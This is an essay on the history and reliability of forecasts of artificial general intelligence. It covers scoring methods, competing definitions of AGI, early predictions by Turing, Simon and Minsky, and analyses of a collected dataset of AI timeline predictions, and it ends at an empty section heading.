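# Do forecasters underestimate the time to AGI, and does knowing about past errors help?

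## What does a forecast of AGI claim, and when has it failed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have been forecasting something like it since the 1950s, decades before the term existed, and many of the dates they named have passed. This record has led to a common claim that each generation of researchers underestimates how far away AGI is, even though it knows that earlier generations did the same. Testing this claim requires first establishing what each forecaster committed to and what kind of machine they had in mind.

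### Dates, ranges and probabilities

People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will exist a timeline. Many timelines are a single date, as in "AGI by 2020". Others are a range, say 2015 to 2030, which is hard to score unless the forecaster adds how likely the true date is to fall inside it. The most informative kind is a probability distribution: the forecaster divides 100% among the possible years, with a share left over for "never". Reports of a distribution usually give a few points on it, above all the median date, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. (Confusingly, "median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of forecasters.)

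Suppose three people made forecasts in 2000. Ann said flatly that AGI would exist by 2020. Ben gave it a 50% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2060. Carla gave it a 10% chance by 2020. AGI did not arrive by 2020. That outcome proved Ann wrong but not Ben, who had given it a 50% chance. Carla's forecast did somewhat better than Ben's because she had given that outcome a 90% chance.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ann, who in effect said 100%, scores 1, the worst possible. Ben scores 0.25 and Carla 0.01. If AGI had arrived in 2019, Ann would have scored a perfect 0, Ben 0.25 again, and Carla 0.81.

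Ben's median date also moves later without him changing his mind. In 2000 he put 50% of his probability after 2020, including 40% between 2020 and 2060. Once 2020 passes without AGI, his chance of AGI by 2060 is 40/50, or 80%, and his new median is between 2020 and 2060. So a median that keeps moving later doesn't by itself prove bias.

Ben's skill at this depends on his calibration, which is how closely his stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About half of the things he calls 50% likely should happen. Checking this requires many separate events, and AGI is only one. If a hundred experts each gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2020, there would still be only one outcome to check their forecasts against. Tests of calibration therefore use smaller milestones, such as the best score on some exam by the end of a year. Forecasts with dates still in the future can't be scored yet, a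 problem called censoring.

Real forecasts are more complicated than Ben's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's heading shortens this to a median forecast of 2050. But the two figures together imply that the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and that it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two different questions. A critic who marked the panel down in 2051 for having "predicted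 2050" would be judging the heading rather than the forecast, which implied about a 60% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or not at all.

A forecast also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked half of them for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for its probability by certain fixed years. For the same milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged all the curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%, which was 2047. The procedure is sensible, but the resulting date may match few respondents' own forecasts, and using either wording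 alone would have shifted it by years.

### Which machine?

The oldest milestone is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Machines now pass it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and paid online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a slangy, introverted young person, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. With only minimal instructions, it was picked 36% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the model to struggle with the language and culture. Over 36 games, judges gave 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and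 were undecided in 3. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the English one. A forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2025 was therefore correct if it used Turing's test as the measure.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have been predicting when AI will pass two harder versions of the test. A "weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test and meet other criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The criteria for a "general" AI are much harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists them: a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask the machine, broad exam questions, interview-level programming problems, and the robotic assembly of a detailed model car. In July 2026, the page for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed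 September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one. The dates are about three years apart only because the definitions differ.

Most current definitions of AGI concern cognitive work, but they differ over whose work and how much of it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute panel's definition required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, measured across ten domains such as reasoning and memory. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A machine could equal an educated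 adult and still lose to the best tax lawyers and radiologists, so the same person could consistently forecast a near date under one definition and a distant date under the other. The Decoder relayed a report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI instead tied AGI to profit, requiring systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion.

The strictest definitions cover all work, including physical work. Surveys of researchers mostly concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Their definition requires only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone has deployed them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) was meant to update, used the same name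 for a weaker standard, performance at least as good as a typical human's, so its HLMI dates are for a different milestone from those of Grace and colleagues.

Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group of respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for all tasks. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers wrote that they did not know the reason for the gap. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that people may picture physical labour when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks, or that they may mistakenly forecast when employers will adopt the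 machines. One could therefore quote this survey as evidence that experts expect human-level AI soon, or that they expect it in the next century.

### Has AGI already arrived?

This is disputed as of December 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its results. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, it scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says that a stronger internal model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and checked it. Astra scored only 72.6%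 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the release with "Welcome to the AGI era", but at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Researchers at Google DeepMind had made a similar complaint in March. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fill the gap by comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, but it found that good tests were still missing for several of them, including learning and social cognition.

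Some academics had reached Brockman's conclusion earlier and argued for it more fully. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they argue that no person is perfect or masters every field, so neither should be required of machines, and that current models already hold adequate conversations and solve PhD-level problems in several subjects. Others date AGI's arrival to 2023. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first models that had a general command of language. Musser also quotes doubters. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn, and Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, finds that Astra works faster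 than he does but lacks a creative spark.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Chen and colleagues may well be right that today's models have the general competence of an individual person, but it would still be false that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

Whether an old forecast failed, however, depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI arrived in 2023, a 1995 forecast of 2020 was three years too early, and a forecast of 2060 was 37 years too late. Counting the 2020 forecast as a serious failure assumes that AGI has not arrived. If AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, that assumption still looks reasonable, given how unevenly Astra performs on practical tasks, though it is much less secure than it was even two years ago. For forecasters who meant only the ability to hold a conversation, the assumption is false.

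### Too early, too late, and three claims in one

The usual words for forecasting errors are ambiguous. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, call earlier dates "more optimistic", though a person who fears AGI would use the word for later ones. "Underestimate" is more confusing, because a forecast date is too early if it underestimates the time to AGI and too late if it underestimates progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* uses the word in the second sense. The median expert in its survey expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

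The terms "too early" and "too late" avoid this confusion. A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, as Ann's did, and too late if the event happens before that date. For probabilities, the terms apply to a whole set of forecasts. The set is too early if fewer events happen by the forecast dates than the stated probabilities imply.

In these terms, the saying that each generation underestimates the distance to AGI bundles together three claims, which could be true or false separately.

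One claim is that forecasts of AGI have been too early on average. Testing it requires a fair sample of forecasts, including forgotten cautious ones and not just famous mistakes. It also requires a way to handle forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived.

Another claim is that the error recurred in each generation. An average over the whole record can hide whether it did, since a burst of confident forecasts in the 1960s could make the average too early even if everyone afterwards had been careful. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence from each period. For recent periods, that evidence has to come largely from forecasts of smaller milestones, because most of the recent dates forecast for AGI itself have not yet arrived.

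The last claim is that the error persists even among people who know about past errors. This claim is what makes the saying striking, and it is the hardest to test. Researchers in 1960 had no history of failed forecasts to learn from, so their mistakes are not evidence for or against it. A test needs forecasters who demonstrably knew about the past errors, and preferably a comparison with similar forecasters who did not.

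## What did researchers predict between 1950 and 2010?

The earliest predicted date that people still quote comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses the figure, describing it as a 70% chance of fooling a person, when Turing's threshold was only 30%.

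Turing thought the computer would need a storage capacity of about a billion bits, some 6,000 times that of the 1950 Manchester machine. According to Brooks, he also estimated that sixty programmers could write the software in fifty years. The hardware arrived almost on schedule, since a billion bits is about 125 megabytes, an ordinary amount of memory for a home computer in 2000, but the programming took longer. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 36% of the time even when it had minimal instructions, which exceeded Turing's standard of 30%. An earlier program may have met that standard, so his date was at most 25 years too early.

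Turing sounded far more cautious in a BBC discussion in January 1952, when he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". His 1950 paper had forecast success by the turn of the century, but in an easier game, which was short and required the machine to fool only three interrogators in ten. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who quotes the 1952 remark in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, therefore goes too far in concluding that the earlier forecast is a myth. In the games of 2025, interrogators could ask what they liked, but only for five minutes. If those games count as the harder kind, Turing's 1950 forecast was too early and his 1952 one was too late.

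### The chess champion

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who later won a Nobel prize, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
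| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Not by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a person had posed in the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to score, since Simon did not say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs | Not by 1967, and not since |

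Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's reasoning at length. He first distinguished two kinds of problem. A well-structured problem, such as scheduling a factory, has numerical variables, a clear goal and a known method of solution. Most of what executives decide is ill-structured. A sick-leave policy, for example, is made of words, and there is no formula for writing a good one. Computers had so far handled only well-structured problems. Simon argued that they could now tackle ill-structured ones by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

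Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. One, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another learned to tell two handwritten characters apart. Others designed small electric motors, played fair checkers or played rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer in Illinois composed music that a "competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", but then gave ten-year deadlines. His only prediction about anything like AGI was that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and he gave no date for it.

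Some listeners objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman. Hans Berliner, who later wrote chess programs, had read the articles on the program behind the chess prediction. In a memoir reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing because he "knew too much about chess". The program had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses even against people. So a chess expert could see a problem in 1957 that the programming experts missed. However, Berliner wrote this after Deep Blue's victory and Simon's death, and people tend to remember their past judgments as better than they were.

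Deep Blue, the program that eventually became champion, didn't support Simon's reasons for his prediction either. Berliner notes that it won by brute force, searching enormous numbers of positions, and did not play in the style of cognitive psychology. Many of AI's founders had treated chess as a stand-in for intelligence in general. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the sources of the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck which says the founders believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Even a perfect forecast of when a computer would become chess champion would therefore have misled anyone who used it to predict when AGI would arrive.

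Simon stood by his predictions. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that he acknowledged being off by a factor of four, since chess took forty years instead of ten. But when a computer scientist wrote to ask for the reference, he replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). "Some people never seem to learn," he added. Berliner remembers a different defence, that bold predictions galvanise a field toward important goals. If Simon was partly trying to motivate researchers, the ten years were not purely his best estimate, and the error is weaker evidence about his judgement than it seems.

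### Within twenty years, within a generation

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He published it in 1960, which made the deadline 1980. Many writers date it to 1965, which moves the deadline to 1985. They probably do so because his book *The Shape of Automation* came out that year. *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* lists whether machines would manage the corporation as one of the book's three subjects.

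The sentence comes from a passage about jobs, and Muehlhauser thinks this context changes its meaning. Simon was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, which holds that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. If a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at repairing pipes, it is more efficient to have machines keep the books and people repair the pipes, even though the machine is better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work on rough terrain, some manual jobs, some unprogrammed problem solving and face-to-face service. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued similarly in its abstract for *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) that the choice between man and computer comes to depend less on feasibility than on economics.

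Muehlhauser infers that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level AI. He is right if the standard is the HLMI of the later surveys, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people, because Simon denied that they would be cheaper. But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of any work, and no machine of 1980 came close to that. Comparative advantage doesn't weaken his claim, because it applies even when one side can do everything. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but he was still too early about what machines could do.

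Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, but the forecast is nearly impossible to refute because he said "may" and some of his audience outlived him. In 1967 he was more definite, predicting that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to programs that learned to play games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with sentences in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his deadline was in the 1990s. By then a machine could beat Kasparov at chess, but none could hold an open-ended conversation or translate a novel well, so Minsky's forecast was too early.

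It is harder to establish how many of their colleagues agreed. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that John McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, but Moravec's account is second-hand and was written 25 years later. McCarthy said in 2006 that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought". The statistician I. J. Good published several predicted dates for a machine far beyond human intellect, the earliest being 1978. However, Muehlhauser found no statement about how long human-level AI would take in the vast majority of early AI publications, so the famous forecasts come from the few researchers who chose to make one.

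### Three to eight years

The most extreme quotation from the period is probably not genuine. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this was wishful, and that many said "give us 15 years". The estimate attributed to Minsky implied human-level AI by 1978 at the latest, and the other researchers' estimate implied 1985.

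Minsky denied saying it. According to histories of the field by McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both cited by Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a rebuttal soon afterwards. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that Darrach never saw the robot work, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit, although Darrach describes following it down a corridor at four miles an hour.

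Darrach's article has many errors that anyone can check. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach was right that Shakey had pushed a ramp up to a platform and pushed a block off it, in October 1969. He also wrote, without attributing the forecast to anyone, that the chess program Mac Hack would "probably master the masters" in four or five years, or by 1975.

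The "three to eight years" figure shouldn't count as Minsky's forecast, because its only source is Darrach, a reporter whose other quotations were disowned by the people concerned, and it is far shorter than anything Minsky had published. The "15 years" remark has the same weakness, since it comes from the same article. The evidence for Minsky's rebuttal is also second-hand, because Muehlhauser could not find a copy. Minsky later claimed, when he had good reason to remember himself as cautious, that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time that a truly intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". The oldest source Muehlhauser found for McCarthy saying anything similar dates from 1977.

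### The cautious ones

Many people who knew the subject did not share this optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, argued that computers were good at long numerical calculations and poor at much else. McCarthy called this picture "almost completely false". Minsky said that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it just had more memory, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) Minsky also offered bets on how quickly the computer might one day read print and handwriting. Pierce called them "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

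The early dates rested on an assumption, implied by Turing's billion bits and Minsky's bigger memory, that the hardware was nearly sufficient and that clever people could finish the programming in a few decades. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had been at Dartmouth, doubted this. He told the same panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component did a simple, describable job and groups of components worked together. Such a machine might be "very difficult for humans to invent". The neural networks that eventually succeeded at both tasks do spread their functions over many simple units, as he suggested, although they run on conventional digital machines.

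In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He gave no year for them, so his forecast can't be scored the way Simon's can, but it was broadly right for the following decades. He also warned that technological predictions are usually too conservative, because people assume linear growth when growth is exponential.

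J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was cautious in another way, by giving a very wide range. His 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* cites an Air Force study group that expected that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." That range was almost useless for planning, but it fairly reflected what anyone knew at the time.

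The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the fullest critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND report. He argued that work on games, translation and pattern recognition had in each case succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled, and that researchers were wrong to treat the early successes as steps toward human intelligence. He thought that people, instead of searching lists of possibilities under explicit rules, notice what matters in a situation and cope with ambiguity, and that the programs of the day could do neither.

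Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he concluded that it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. According to Muehlhauser, later writers also found Dreyfus right on many points, including Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The report gained some support a year after it appeared, when an American advisory committee found that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not "in immediate prospect". AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and those who answered him often misstated his claims.

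Dreyfus's worst mistake was to claim too much. He repeatedly wrote that a "digital computer" could not do a task when his argument applied only to digital computers running programs of explicit symbolic rules. Digital computers that learned from data now translate and recognise patterns well, so the wider claim, taken literally, is false. His argument also gave no date, so someone persuaded by it in 1965 had good reason to distrust Simon's predicted date of 1980 but no way of choosing between 2000 and 2100.

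Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, who turned out to be right. He admits that he can't know how Dreyfus's writing would have seemed to someone who had not seen the next fifty years.

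### The money goes, and comes back

Funders lost patience in stages. After the translation committee reported in 1966, the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for that research almost disappeared. Around 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its spending on AI, and the British government, relying on a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, ended support at all but two universities. People now call this kind of funding slump an AI winter.

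Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The engineer Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974 and the problems "looking more difficult" a few years later. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, considers the name "AI winters" simplistic, but notes that scholars have identified overoptimistic projections as one cause of the loss of funding.

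Researchers dropped the habit of publishing near dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser attributes this partly to experts having learned from the earlier failures. Concern about funding may also explain some of the reticence. In June 1972, ten men, mostly AI researchers, met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of intelligent machines, and McCarthy told them it was "too early to speculate". Powell finds such statements disingenuous, since the group speculated freely about machine tyranny and loss of control, and argues that threats to funding were part of the reason for them. Researchers who avoided predictions to protect their funding may not have changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, estimates ranged from under twenty years to over fifty.

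Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

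Some observers of this boom expected slow progress, although popular histories often treat it as a repeat of the same mistake. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened in language that fits the popular reading, comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. The rest of the article dwelt on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and predicted many more years of effort before computer thought rose "above the idiot level". Crevier, who lived through the boom, recalled that broad AI still seemed many years away and that the excitement was about capturing one expert's decisions at a time. In 1984, the same *Fortune* writer reported Minsky's view that the new systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The phrase "AI winter" also dates from that year, when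 senior researchers used it to warn against inflated expectations.

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was mainly about profitable narrow systems, and the evidence supports him. People did oversell those systems, and some stood to gain from doing so. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that Feigenbaum, who was urging Americans to join the computer revolution, had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. The Japanese project ended in the 1990s well short of its aims. But investors' disappointment with expert systems is not evidence that anyone forecast AGI too soon, so the boom mostly falls outside the record of AGI timelines.

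### Counting operations

The largest early collection of AGI forecasts, which contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled, contains only three forecasts that individuals published between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Moravec and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. None of the three had much to do with expert systems. Unlike the founders, both men thought the hardware was far from sufficient and that its growth would determine when AGI arrived.

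Forecasters using this method estimate how many operations a second the human brain performs, work out how fast the computing power that a given sum buys has been growing, and extend that trend until it reaches the brain's speed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to estimate that the whole brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

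Moravec's forecast improved on "within a generation" because a critic can check each step separately. The hardware trend held up well, and supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second before 2010. None of them performed like a person, so his first date was sound for hardware but too early for humanlike machines. The weak step was from computing power to intelligence. Shannon had identified that problem in 1963, when he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain, nobody would know how to connect them. Moravec's date for cheap personal computers has not arrived yet.

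Waltz's forecast uses the same kind of extrapolation and has the same gap. Two authors are a very small sample for two decades, and both reasoned from the same trend.

### Who was too early?

Dated forecasts became common again in the 1990s, but they came from different people. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection to a close group of futurists, many of whom discussed the consequences of superhuman AI on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. Their forecasts were mostly for dates decades away. The best-known date from the futurists of the time, Ray Kurzweil's 2029, is still in the future.

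The evidence that researchers expected AGI too soon comes mainly from the founders. Simon's date of 1980 and Minsky's "within a generation" were clearly too early, and the chess date was too early by thirty years. Without the *Life* quotation, the founders look less reckless, but their forecasts were still too early. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s published too few dates to show that they repeated the error, and most of the futurists' dates had not yet passed by 2010. Even for the founders, the surviving forecasts come disproportionately from people confident enough to publish one. Shannon thought the bridge was a long way off but never named a year, so his view is barely reflected in the count.

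## Do published predictions lean toward early dates?

We need obscure predictions as well as famous ones to tell whether the founders' early dates were typical. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They concluded that forecasters tend to predict AGI is 15 to 25 years away, and that this is true of experts and non-experts alike. Writers were still repeating both findings in 2026, although Armstrong and Sotala had conceded ten years earlier that the finding about experts rested on a mistake.

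Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a timeline. The other 162 included philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. An analysis of dates has to leave these out, which tilts the sample toward early dates. In a blog post about the same data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong noticed that nobody in the collection before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible, so they were left out, while later sceptics were more likely to give a timeline, such as "in a century or two", and so were included.

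### From remarks to dates

Very few of the 95 forecasters had named a year and given it a 50% chance, so Armstrong read extracts and reduced each forecast to a single date. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. For a survey he took the median expert's answer, so a poll of dozens of people counted as one prediction. Some forecasters gave dates only for machines somewhat below or far above human level. Armstrong used those dates unchanged, reasoning that both kinds were rare and about equally common.

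Vague phrases were harder to turn into a single date. If someone wrote in 1990 that AI would arrive "within thirty years", the date is 2020 if thirty years is the forecast, and 2005, the midpoint, if it is the end of a range. AI Impacts, a research project on human-level AI, later re-examined the collection and pointed out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) that the midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant about the same thing. Armstrong acknowledged the guesswork, published the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data*, and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. He also disclosed that the collection included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

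AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI or that came from biased searches. It also added some missing predictions, leaving a total of 65. Their median date under Armstrong's rules was still 2030. When AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the median moved seven years later, to 2037. This rule can instead err toward late dates, since someone who says AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

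### A bulge at twenty years

According to an old joke, AGI is always twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work look important, but far enough off that the researcher will retire before anyone can prove the prediction wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Together that is 34 of 95, a noticeable cluster, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. Seven gave dates after 2100, and expert forecasts commonly differed by fifty years. When two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of these predictions were bound to be poor whenever AGI arrived. We can't tell from the spread whether the poor ones were too early or too late.

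The bulge is weaker evidence for the joke than it looks, because Armstrong chose the window after seeing the data. His blog post began with the stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years off. The predictions didn't fit that very well, so he suggested 15 to 25 years, and the paper then presented that range as the folk theory under test. Any set of forecasts has a most common distance, so a window chosen around it afterwards will contain many forecasts. The paper did call the expert bulge only "weak evidence".

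Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012. The failed predictions had placed AGI about as many years away as the rest, so the pair inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, without AGI, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though the forecasters' habits never changed. If the failed predictions in a real collection look just like the full set, forecasters'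 habits probably did change, and the early forecasts are a poor guide to the later ones.

A direct comparison of earlier and later predictions avoids the problem. In the cleaned data, all six predictions from before 1980 were for dates less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6% of the time, so the earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic. Predictions from before and after 2000 were similar, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and how far ahead its date was came to only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so large differences would be surprising.

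### Just before the predictor dies

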